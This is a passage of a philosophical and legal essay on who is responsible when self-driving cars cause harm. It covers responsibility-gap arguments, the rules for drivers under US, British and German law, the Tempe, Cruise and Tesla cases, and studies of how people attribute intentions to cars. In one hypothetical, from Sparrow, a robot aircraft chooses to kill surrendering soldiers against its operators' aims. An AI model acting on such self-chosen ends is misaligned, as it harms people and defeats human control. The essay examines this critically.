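2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can fully control or predict what it does.
3. So neither is responsible for some of what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So some harms will have nobody who is responsible for them.

Step 4 adds to Matthias's argument, which covers only human responsibility. He thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

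He doesn't claim that blameless accidents are new. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by radio and loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. But suppose the rover steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain since landing, and falls into a hole. Its programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the decision that led to the fall depended on experience the rover gained on Mars.

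Step 2 is weaker for the taxi than for the rover, because the taxi's network stopped learning before the company released it, so the company could test that exact network as much as it liked. But Matthias also argues that nobody can tell from a trained network's settings what it has learned, and no set of tests covers every object that someone might carry across a road.

Suppose that faults like this one injure somebody once every 100 million miles on average. A test of 10 million miles would have about a 90% chance of producing no such injury, so a company could miss the problem without being negligent. But over the 270 million miles that Waymo reports for its fleet, the chance of at least one such injury would be about 93%. A company of that size can predict that some object will probably cause its detector to fail, even if it can't predict which one.

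Matthias says that knowledge of this kind doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake. This seems wrong, because people who impose risks on others often know only the odds. A farmer who burns stubble beside a motorway doesn't know whether the smoke will blind anyone, but we can blame her if somebody crashes.

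### Where the argument assumes an agent

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives a version that relies more on agency. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. And if it makes its own choices, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft didn't control its decision. The aircraft itself can't suffer, and Sparrow thinks a machine must be able to suffer before we can punish it or hold it morally responsible.

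Sparrow accepts that an officer would be responsible for a weapon that was merely unpredictable, just as she is when artillery shells land off target. So if anything excuses her, it is that the weapon chose its own target, and this step assumes that the machine is an agent. Matthias's argument doesn't need that assumption, because it would apply to any learning machine that people couldn't predict or control, even if nobody considered it an agent.

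Sparrow's agent is also far more sophisticated than the taxi. It acts on ends that it has in some sense chosen, by reasoning from its own experience. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but who can't fully understand what they are doing. He excuses other people because the agent's ends are its own and not theirs. The passenger chose the taxi's address and the engineers set its penalties, so by this reasoning the taxi belongs in the same category as artillery. It might seem to fit with the child soldiers instead, because Sparrow at one point describes that middle category as including things with internal states that "function as ends", as the taxi's destination arguably does.

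Sparrow's conclusion that armies shouldn't use such weapons also depends on his view that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Road traffic has no equivalent rule. When a child runs out from behind a parked car and a careful driver can't stop in time, we don't conclude that it was wrong to let people drive. So even if the mirror crash leaves a responsibility gap, we would need a further argument to show that the taxi shouldn't have been on the road.

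### The people who might answer for it

The taxi's passenger might be blamed for not watching the road and intervening, despite sitting in the back with no brake pedal. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, accept a duty to watch and intervene for as long as it prevents accidents, but they doubt that people could fulfil it in a car that drives better than the average human. They cite German figures for 2005 to 2009, when cars had about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres, or one every 97 years at 15,000 kilometres a year. Few people could stay alert for so rare an event with nothing else to do. If people typically can't intervene in time, they say, publicly blaming them for a death is a form of defamation.

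The company's remote staff couldn't have helped either, because the taxi registered an empty lane and had no reason to ask them about it.

The engineers come closer to having control, because they chose the training scenes and designed the tests. But in the example, none of them foresaw the mirror or should have foreseen it. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), adds that large teams build such machines and that no member of the team controls the finished product. Even if they deserved some blame, each person's share might be very small compared with the injury.

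The company as a whole had the most control. It decided how much testing was enough and which streets the taxis would use, and it could foresee that the taxis would eventually hurt someone. But foreseeing this isn't enough for blame, since bus companies can also foresee accidents and aren't to blame for the unavoidable ones. Blame also depends on whether the company took a reasonable risk, and in the example it did.

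The taxi itself lacks responsible agency, because it can't understand a complaint about its driving. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* goes further and argues that robots could never be appropriate targets of moral responsibility, because engineered products can't have the kind of autonomy it requires. This is debatable for future machines, since people don't choose their genes or their upbringing either, but the conclusion about the taxi doesn't depend on it.

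### Sharing the cost among users

Even if nobody is to blame for a crash, someone has to pay for the victims' care. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that everyone who uses self-driving cars should share the cost. They think the manufacturer is the obvious candidate, but worry that full liability would discourage companies from developing cars that could save lives. Each user knowingly takes part in an activity that puts others at risk, which makes her responsible for that risk, though not blameworthy. Users could pay through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps partly according to distance travelled.

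To use invented figures, if a crash like this one costs $2 million and happens once every 100 million miles, users would have to pay 2 cents a mile to cover it, or 10 cents for a five-mile ride. The woman is compensated, and the passenger pays no more than someone who took an identical ride without a crash.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject holding the passenger responsible for the whole crash, because only luck separates her from the other passengers. They acknowledge that we often treat human drivers this way. Someone who speeds and hits a child faces far more blame than someone who speeds down an empty street. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this practice, but held that a driver who was entirely without fault has nothing to reproach himself for. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is ever entirely without fault, since every trip puts other people at some risk. If luck mattered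 whenever there was any fault, even the most careful driver could be gravely guilty because of bad luck, which they consider absurd.

The proposal fits a privately owned car better than a hired taxi. The passenger uses the taxi for ten minutes, whereas the company uses it all day and makes money from it. The company could pay the insurance and include it in the fare, but it shouldn't be able to pass on every cost of its own mistakes. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree that manufacturers should keep some liability, partly to give them a reason to keep making their cars safer.

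Patrick Lin raises a further objection. If self-driving cars cut annual road deaths in the United States from 32,000 to 16,000, they might do so by saving 20,000 people while killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that we should look at people's risks beforehand, not at who dies. A modern windscreen may occasionally delay a rescue, but having one is still in everyone's interest. They admit that this answer fails if the cars increase the risk to some identifiable group.

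People carrying mirrors are hardly such a group, since almost anyone might carry one a few times in their life. But if the same network were also slow to detect wheelchair users, they might face a greater risk than before so that everyone else could be safer. Insurance would compensate the people the taxis hit, but it wouldn't make the arrangement fair.

### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher thinks compensation is an easier problem than punishment. A legislature can make companies pay without proof of fault, or set up a public fund, but it can't create a guilty person in the same way. He argues that people who suffer harm tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more harm, often without any human having intended it or been reckless or grossly negligent. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, a mismatch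 Danaher calls a retribution gap.

In the mirror crash, the woman might get her $2 million and still want somebody punished. If nobody is, someone who believes in retribution needn't think anything has gone wrong, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this but worries about scapegoats. The public might blame whichever engineer approved the detector, even though she did her job well.

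*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether intuitions in favour of retribution deserve this much weight. If its argument succeeds, the woman's anger is understandable but doesn't justify punishing anyone. The practical danger remains, since people may still act on these intuitions.

Danaher also considers treating a company's senior managers like military commanders, who are held responsible for what their troops do. Managers who knew the rule in advance might be more careful about what they released. But if the managers in the mirror case had already been as careful as they should, punishing them would satisfy the public, but they would not deserve the punishment.

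### Unpredictable tools and reasonable risks

Nyholm, like Köhler, denies that unpredictability excuses someone who knowingly uses an unpredictable device. If a café owner buys a coffee machine that she knows sometimes sprays boiling water, and it scalds a customer, the fact that she couldn't predict when it would happen does not excuse her.

This answers Matthias on an important point. The company couldn't predict that its taxi would fail to register a woman behind a mirror, but it knew the detector would sometimes fail, and it chose to put the taxis on the road. So it is the right party to explain the crash and defend the decision to run that risk. But the café owner is to blame because the danger was serious and she could easily have avoided it. The taxi company took a much smaller risk for a much better reason, so it has a defence that she lacks if that risk was reasonable.

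Köhler accepts this result. He thinks that when a risk was low enough and everyone took due care, we should call the outcome an accident for which no one is responsible, as we would with any other tool. There would then be no responsibility gap, because the outcome doesn't call for anyone to be responsible. This seems right about blame, but it doesn't settle whether the company owes the woman something, since her injury was a predictable consequence of a business that other people profit from.

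If one company trained the detector, another built the lidar and a third runs the taxis, Nyholm's five questions may not settle whether anyone is morally responsible. Each company might know something relevant that the others don't, and they might never have discussed mirrors.

### Keeping people in control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask how people should design and organise autonomous systems so that someone remains responsible for what they do. In 2018 they proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control, neither of which requires a person to steer the car or even watch it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does to at least one human who understands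 both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The taxi usually meets the tracking condition, since it slows for people in the road, as its designers want. In the crash it missed a relevant fact, and whether that was a failure of control depends on how reliable the tracking has to be. The account draws on a theory of responsibility that doesn't require people to respond correctly to every reason every time, and it would be odd to hold a taxi to a stricter standard. One late reaction in many millions of miles doesn't show that the company lacked control, though a pattern of late reactions might.

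The tracing condition is useful even in this case. If the engineers know how poorly the network handles reflections but have no say over when the taxis go out, and the manager who decides has never heard about the problem, then nobody has both the knowledge and the authority. In a better-run company, a safety director would understand the detector's known weaknesses and know that she must answer for the decision to release it. She still wouldn't be to blame for the mirror crash if she had done her job properly. Meaningful human control can prevent responsibility gaps caused by bad organisation, but it doesn't guarantee that someone is to blame for every injury.

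### What someone could still owe the woman

Most of the argument so far has been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps in 2021, only one of which concerns blame. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the mirror crash.

| Gap | What may be missing | After the mirror crash |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | someone we can fairly blame | nobody, if everyone took due care |
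| Moral accountability | someone who can explain the conduct to those it affects | an engineer, if she can find out why the network was late |
| Public accountability | an organisation that answers to public bodies | the company, if it gives investigators its records |
| Active responsibility | people who see it as their job to prevent harm | the company's safety staff, who should now test with mirrors |

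The other three gaps can close even if nobody is culpable. The hardest part may be explaining what went wrong. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect such an explanation, and that it gets harder to give as systems become more complex. If the engineers can say only that the network assigned a low probability to a person being there, they have described the failure without explaining it. A company that deploys a network its engineers can't investigate has created an accountability gap, even if its safety record is good.

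The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that people who develop such systems should take responsibility for the harm they do, even when the developers aren't to blame. He calls their connection to that harm moral entanglement. A parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window should apologise and offer to pay for it, even though she couldn't have prevented it, because being the child's parent is part of who she is. Goetze thinks computing professionals have a similar relationship to what they build.

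On this view, the engineer who trained the detector should want to find out how the woman's leg was injured, help to put things right, and acknowledge her own part in it. A decent engineer would probably feel this way, but it is less clear what each of 300 engineers owes. It would be absurd for all of them to apologise separately. The company can apologise, pay and change its tests on their behalf, provided that the apology doesn't replace the payment or the changes.

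### Accepting responsibility in advance

List, whose account of agency covers companies as well as robots, argued in 2021 that the two raise similar problems. A company can do harm that no single employee is to blame for, and we respond partly by holding the company itself responsible. List thinks an artificial system could in principle also be a responsible agent. He suggests regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are built to function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability.

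The taxi fails the first test, so somebody would have to take on the liability before it drove. The company is the natural choice, since it has money and can answer criticism. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow with a related proposal they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing would agree in advance to be responsible for what a military robot does, even if she had no other connection with its actions.

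With an advance agreement, the woman in the mirror crash would know whom to approach and wouldn't have to prove that anyone was negligent. But people probably can't take on guilt by agreement the way they can take on a debt. If the company's chief executive had promised to answer for everything its taxis did, he would have to explain the crash and see that the company paid for it. He still wouldn't have done anything wrong that evening, and sending him to prison would be just as unfair as if he had never made the promise.

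### What calling the taxi an agent changes

Suppose two people agree on all the facts of the crash, but only one calls the taxi an agent. She says the taxi was trying to avoid people and wrongly represented the lane as empty. The other says a detector failed and the brakes came on late. They should hold the same people responsible, because the choice of description doesn't change how much control those people had, what they knew or whether the risk was reasonable. Basic agency doesn't make the taxi able to answer for what it did or change what the company knew.

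If a much more sophisticated car could choose its own ends, understand why the woman was angry and decide to drive differently, we might have to share responsibility with it or even transfer some to it.

Describing the taxi in terms of goals and representations can still help us find out who is responsible. If the taxi had registered the woman in time but braked late because the planner gave too much weight to avoiding delay, the injury would be the same. But someone would have set that weight, and we could ask them why they thought saving a few seconds was worth the risk.

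The word can also mislead. Danaher warns that companies might have an incentive to make robots that people readily blame, because this would deflect blame from the companies. If a sorrowful voice in the taxi apologised to the woman for its mistake, she might think the culprit had admitted fault. She would do better to ask the company how it decided the detector was good enough.

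## How the law assigns responsibility

The woman with the mirror has medical bills whether or not anyone is to blame for her injury. A court that hears her claim can't wait for philosophers to agree on what an agent is, and it doesn't need to, because legal rules attach duties to positions such as driver, manufacturer or insurer, and a legislature can decide who holds each one. With self-driving cars, the driver's position has been the hardest to fill.

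### Who counts as the driver

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards. Many of those standards mention a driver, whom the rules define as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system". Google's car would have no such occupant, so the company suggested that NHTSA could ignore the word "driver" for this car, apply it to the driving software, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position.

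NHTSA (2016) replied the following February that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Like List and Pettit's test for an agent, this test is functional, since it depends only on what performs the task. But NHTSA also called this driver "an item of motor vehicle equipment", a description people would be unlikely to use for a party that could owe compensation.

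The letter interpreted standards for building cars, not traffic law or the law on who pays for injuries. Even within those standards, calling the software the driver often didn't help Google. One standard says that a foot control must activate the brakes. NHTSA observed that this driver had neither feet nor hands, and concluded that Google would need an exemption or a change in the rule. Another standard says that warning lights must be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that they need only be "visible" to the software, but it had no way of testing this, so it couldn't conclude that the car complied. (A sensible test would check whether the software registers the warning and responds to it, which is close to checking for a representation.)

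NHTSA limited its answers to the design Google had described, and warned that it might change or revoke them. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant but said that manufacturers still had to prove their cars met federal safety standards, according to IndustryWeek's *Google car could be its own driver*.

With driver assistance, a court can usually find a human driver, even if that person denies driving. *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things* (Gaakeer, 2024) describes a man in the Netherlands who was fined €230 for using a hand-held phone in his Tesla. He argued that he was not the driver because Autopilot was on. The county court rejected this because he had told it that he regularly held the wheel, since otherwise the system would warn him three times and switch itself off. On appeal he compared himself to a driving instructor, who may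 hold a phone while a pupil drives. But a pupil watches the road, and a driver assistance system needs its user to do that.

### A British driver who isn't driving

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats a human as the driver of some self-driving cars but removes much of a driver's usual responsibility. It applies to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, some of which will need a person on board who can take over. While the car drives itself, that person is the "user-in-charge", meaning that she is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. She counts as the driver for the purposes of traffic law, but this doesn't mean she brought about what the car did, and she commits no offence arising from the way it drives. The Act thus gives the title of driver to someone who isn't driving, unlike NHTSA, which called Google's software the driver because it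 drove.

She keeps the duties unrelated to how the car moves. The immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she can't be drunk or unlicensed. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or leaving the car after it has stopped somewhere illegal. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

Her main duty is to take back control when the car alerts her. Suppose it gives her ten seconds' notice of some roadworks. She commits no offence if the car speeds within those ten seconds. If she is still reading after twelve seconds and the car speeds then, she has usually committed an offence, even though the software is still driving. The exception is when the speeding results from the car breaching certain requirements of its authorisation. To rely on the immunity in court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and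 that her time hadn't run out, so the car's record of when it alerted her may decide the case.

Under the Act, if the car's own driving has already put it on course for a collision when a person takes the wheel, that person isn't guilty of the resulting offence unless their driving also contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity". According to SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, this will be the company that develops the car, or perhaps its software supplier, and it is ultimately responsible for keeping the car up to the required standard. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* notes that the government may suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle "commits any traffic infraction", so the company can lose the authorisation for an infraction the car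 commits.

A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi is not a user-in-charge, because she can't reach the controls. The Act relies on licensed operators for such vehicles, and it makes it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight.

Most of this is not yet in force. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027 (*Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*), and Jones Day expects it to come fully into force from late that year (*Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme*, 2026). Permits for driverless passenger services have come sooner. Lightwood told Parliament in April that the government was laying the regulations (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026), and applications opened on 22 May (Department for Transport, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*,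 2026). In early September the permit route was still unused. The journalist Popa reported that Wayve's cars on the Uber network had private hire licences instead, which legally require a human (*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026).

The safety standard is also still a draft. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation from June, proposes that authorised cars be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It describes this as a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted something more ambitious. The consultation describes careful driving by what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the state of the road. An examiner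 could therefore apply the standard to a car without deciding whether the car can care about anyone.

### Germany's supervisor and California's notices

Germany has allowed cars to operate without a driver in approved areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a technical supervisor for each such car, a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. The role resembles remote assistance, except that the law creates the post and sets its duties.

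Under German law, an injured person would normally claim from the car's keeper, roughly whoever runs it for their own purposes, and from the keeper's insurer. The keeper is liable for injuries the car causes in operation even if nobody was careless, except in cases of force majeure. This rule had long applied to ordinary cars, so removing the driver left the main source of compensation in place.

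In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. A state law passed in 2024 and effective from July 2026 lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine, but the department also controls the company's permits, so a long run of notices could harm the company much more than a fine would.

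### Tempe and San Francisco

Only the human operator faced criminal charges over the Tempe crash. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors in Maricopa County charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

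The NTSB had named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as part of the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of operators. Her plea meant that no jury weighed her inattention against software that had never classified the victim as a pedestrian and a design that held back the brakes. It is easier to prove that one person was looking at a phone than that a particular person at a large company was criminally careless about a detector. Danaher's worry about scapegoats seems relevant, although she, unlike the engineer in his scenario, had neglected her job.

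The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman in San Francisco had no operator to charge. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, citing both safety and misrepresentation. The financial penalties that followed were for what Cruise had told officials:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, in a settlement over information that Cruise had withheld about the crash;
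- $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024, for crash reports that left out the dragging;
- $500,000 in November 2024, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report and federal prosecutors deferred the case.

The penalties come to about $2.1 million. The taxi had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, but it hadn't misled anyone the way a company does when it leaves out of a report that its car dragged someone. Regulators could punish the omission without a theory of machine agency, since laws against false reports apply to any company.

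The injured woman reportedly settled her own claim, so the case produced no court ruling on who is liable when a driverless taxi injures someone.

### The verdict against Tesla

The largest of the three awards concerns driver assistance, not a self-driving car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot was on. The car hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

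*Defendant Tesla, Inc.'s Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (Lumish, Boutrous and Clement, 2025) disputes the defects that the plaintiffs alleged. The plaintiffs said that McGee could use Autopilot on a road unsuitable for it, and that the system checked for hands on the wheel, which didn't ensure that he was paying attention. They also said that its emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane, and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla answered that McGee had overridden the cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator, that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that he alone had caused it.

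In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict at $329 million. Tesla owed $200 million of this in punitive damages, plus 33% of the other $129 million, or about $43 million. Its total was therefore about $243 million, the figure in most reports. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

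Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed. In September the victims' side argued that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about the safety of "Autopilot", according to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. On 9 November Tesla was still asking the appeal court to vacate the verdict, as he reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. (In Britain, new restrictions on how companies market automated vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.)

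The two parts of the award against Tesla depend on different ideas of responsibility. The $43 million rests on strict liability, under which a manufacturer owes compensation if a defect in its product helped cause the harm, even if it wasn't careless. In Florida, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

Andrews and DeSanto (2026), in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Defendant-Appellant and Reversal*, argue that the punitive award must be overturned because Tesla met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse, and was less at fault than McGee. They add that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. The argument from industry standards seems the weakest of these, since an industry may not yet know how people will misuse a new feature. McGee's greater share of the fault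 is a better reason to reduce the award than to overturn it, because two parties can both behave very badly.

Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the total it owes to about $170 million. It also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to an amount equal to that share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

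### The mirror crash under three schemes

A driverless taxi has no driver like McGee to bear two-thirds of the fault. Suppose again that the woman with the mirror has lost $2 million. If an inattentive human had been driving, and a jury had divided the fault as it did in Miami, the manufacturer would owe her $660,000. She would have to seek the other $1.34 million from the driver, who might not have it. With nobody at the wheel, how much she recovers depends on her claim against companies, and three kinds of scheme would treat that claim differently.

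| Scheme | What she must show | Who pays her | Result in the mirror crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | someone's carelessness injured her | the careless party | nothing, if everyone took due care |
| Product liability | a defect in the taxi injured her | the manufacturer | uncertain |
| Insurance first | the taxi was driving itself and caused her injury | the taxi's insurer | $2 million |

Under a fault scheme she would lose because the company's testing in the example was reasonable, though she could argue that it should have thought of mirrors, since it tested its taxis with ladders and umbrellas.

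Under product liability, she must show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. Florida courts use two tests for a defect. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. This test probably favours her, because people expect a taxi to stop for a pair of feet on a crosswalk. The second is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The company could argue that its fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and that no practical change would have caught this case. She would need experts to show otherwise, and the company would attack them, as Tesla attacked Missy Cummings and another expert in the Benavides case. A long trial could cost much of what she hoped to recover.

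Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that a British Act of 2018 confirmed insurers' role in compensating people injured by automated vehicles. The insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The dispute over the detector still takes place, but it is between two companies that can afford it, and the woman doesn't have to wait for the outcome to be compensated.

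An insured company still has a financial reason to make its taxis safer, unless insurers charge every company the same premium. At the crash rate assumed earlier, a fair premium is 2 cents a mile. A careless company whose taxis crashed twice as often would pay 4 cents, an extra $5.4 million over 270 million miles.

### Driver, control and foreseeability

Ideas about agency affect some of these rules. NHTSA identified the driver by asking what was driving, and any account of a car's basic agency starts from a similar question. But a legal driver doesn't have to be an agent in any philosophical sense, and under the British Act a person can be the legal driver without driving.

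Criminal liability depends heavily on control, nearly always a human's. In Britain, the user-in-charge becomes liable once the car has asked her to take over and given her time to do so. Vasquez risked conviction because her job was to watch the road and intervene. Deciding that the car had goals of its own would not change either person's liability.

Foreseeability depends more directly on the car's behaviour, because a manufacturer has to consider how people will use its product and how the product will respond. Part of the dispute in the Benavides case was whether Tesla should have designed Autopilot with drivers like McGee in mind. For a driverless taxi, the corresponding question is which situations its software is likely to misread. Engineers will often answer by describing what the car represents and what it is trying to do, and a court can use their answer without ruling on whether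 those descriptions are literally true. Under an insurance-first scheme, the victim can be compensated without anyone answering the question.

Courts can find it harder to deal with what a human driver believed. Gaakeer discusses a Dutch coach driver who stopped for a mother and her five-year-old son at a bicycle crossing in 2001. The mother reached the other side and made a gesture, which he took to mean that the boy was across too. He accelerated and killed the boy, who had fallen on the crossing. The courts held that his reading of the gesture was irrelevant, but Gaakeer thinks it mattered to how guilty he was. If a driverless bus made the same mistake, the bus wouldn't be on trial, but its record of what it had registered could help a court decide whether the company should have built it to check the crossing before acting on the gesture.

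## How people explain and blame a driverless car

Jurors and witnesses form their own view of what a driverless car was trying to do, and most people who share a road with it never see its records. Psychologists have asked whether people explain a driverless car's behaviour the way they explain a human driver's, and whether they blame the two in the same way.

### Intentions in a photograph

Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, showed 49 people pictures of a car in eight everyday situations. They recruited most of the participants on a Swedish university campus. Four situations involved giving way to pedestrians or cyclists, two involved another car in a car park, and two involved the car's battery charge. Twenty-six participants saw pictures with a driver behind the wheel, and the other 23 saw nearly identical pictures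 with no driver. A short caption described what the car was doing, and participants rated on a seven-point scale how intentional its behaviour was.

The average intentionality rating was 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without, a difference that could easily be chance. In both groups, people called some behaviours much more intentional than others. The driverless car scored higher only for the negative behaviours, at 3.71 compared with 2.97. A possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that people excuse a human's bad driving as a slip but assume somebody programmed the car to do whatever it does.

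Participants also rated seven kinds of cause for each behaviour, such as a conscious goal or an uncontrollable event. Only three of the 56 comparisons between the two groups showed a clear difference. Chance alone would produce about that many, but one of the three differences was too large to attribute to chance.

The two groups differed more in how far their members agreed with each other. Petrovych and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is close to 1 when the ratings depend almost entirely on the behaviour, and close to 0 when they depend mostly on who is rating it. For intentionality it was 0.96 with a driver and 0.80 without. Both figures sound high, but they describe the average of a whole group's ratings, in which individual quirks largely cancel out. If R is the figure for a group of k people, a standard formula gives the figure for one person:

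r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With a driver, this is 0.96 / (26 − 25 × 0.96), or 0.48. Without one, it is 0.80 / (23 − 22 × 0.80), or 0.15. So one person's rating is a fairly poor predictor of how others will see a driverless car.

This matters for prediction because people on the road act on their own reading of a car's behaviour, not on the average reading. Suppose a taxi slows near a man at the kerb. A cyclist behind it thinks it is slowing for the man and expects it to speed up once he walks away. A second cyclist thinks it is pulling in to collect a passenger and expects it to stop, so one of them will be surprised. Participants who saw the pictures disagreed on this sort of question when the car had no driver. When they rated whether something in the car's surroundings explained its behaviour, the group figure was 0.64 with a driver and −0.10 without one, and the second figure means there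 was no agreement.

These figures are rough because they rest on only eight behaviours. The 95% confidence interval for the driverless car's 0.80 runs from 0.53 to 0.93. Only 17 of the 23 people in the driverless group said they had noticed that nobody was driving. Some of the others may have imagined a driver, which would make the two averages more alike and might also explain some of the disagreement. The captions also told everyone what the car was doing, whereas people on a street have no captions.

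### Purposes, causes and alternatives

Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked people to explain a car's behavior in their own words. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above and showed seven to each of 54 people in the United States. In one animation, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a lorry, and a child follows the ball.

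For each animation, participants described what the blue car did and then explained it in three ways. Applied to the taxi at the kerb, the explanations might be:

- by purpose: it slowed to avoid hitting the man;
- by mechanism: it slowed because a man had walked up to the kerb;
- by counterfactual: if the man had stayed by the wall, it would have kept its speed.

Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations, leaving out the plain descriptions. Explanations by purpose and by mechanism both scored slightly higher for quality than counterfactual ones, by about the same margin, so asking people for a purpose didn't produce better explanations than asking them for a cause. But many explanations mixed the types, and the best predictor of a high score was how much the raters thought an explanation mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. This held whichever question the writer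 had been answering.

In earlier experiments, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne found that people preferred counterfactuals. Their participants judged explanations of a program that could apply a simple rule to decide whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people are more inclined to treat a system as complex as a self-driving car as an agent, and so want to hear its reasons. They may also have put counterfactuals at a disadvantage by asking in their instructions how the scene would have to change for the car to act differently. But a counterfactual can make the car's purpose obvious, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the child."

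People also mentioned purposes without being asked to. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to". However, the writers already knew the car's destination and another question mentioned "its goal", which weakens this evidence.

Half the writers read that the blue car was a "self-driving car", and the other half read only "car". The label made no detectable difference to how much their explanations referred to purposes or how good the raters thought the explanations were. However, the second group read nothing about a human driver, and the raters all answered questions about a self-driving car. The experiment therefore suggests that people write about a self-driving car's purposes as readily as about an ordinary car's, but it can't show whether they would find the same explanation more convincing if they knew a person was driving.

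A satisfying explanation may also be false. If a Waymo car stops for a school bus and then drives past it, an onlooker might say that the car got impatient, and a listener might find this convincing. In one such case, Waymo said the car had wrongly registered that it was blocking the bus. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explaining a car's behavior by its purpose helps people predict what it will do next.

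### What the car can see

Even someone who is right about a car's purpose can't predict what it will do without knowing what it has detected. Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that to understand a robot, people have to judge what it knows about its surroundings through its sensors, which is particularly difficult because most people don't know how those sensors work.

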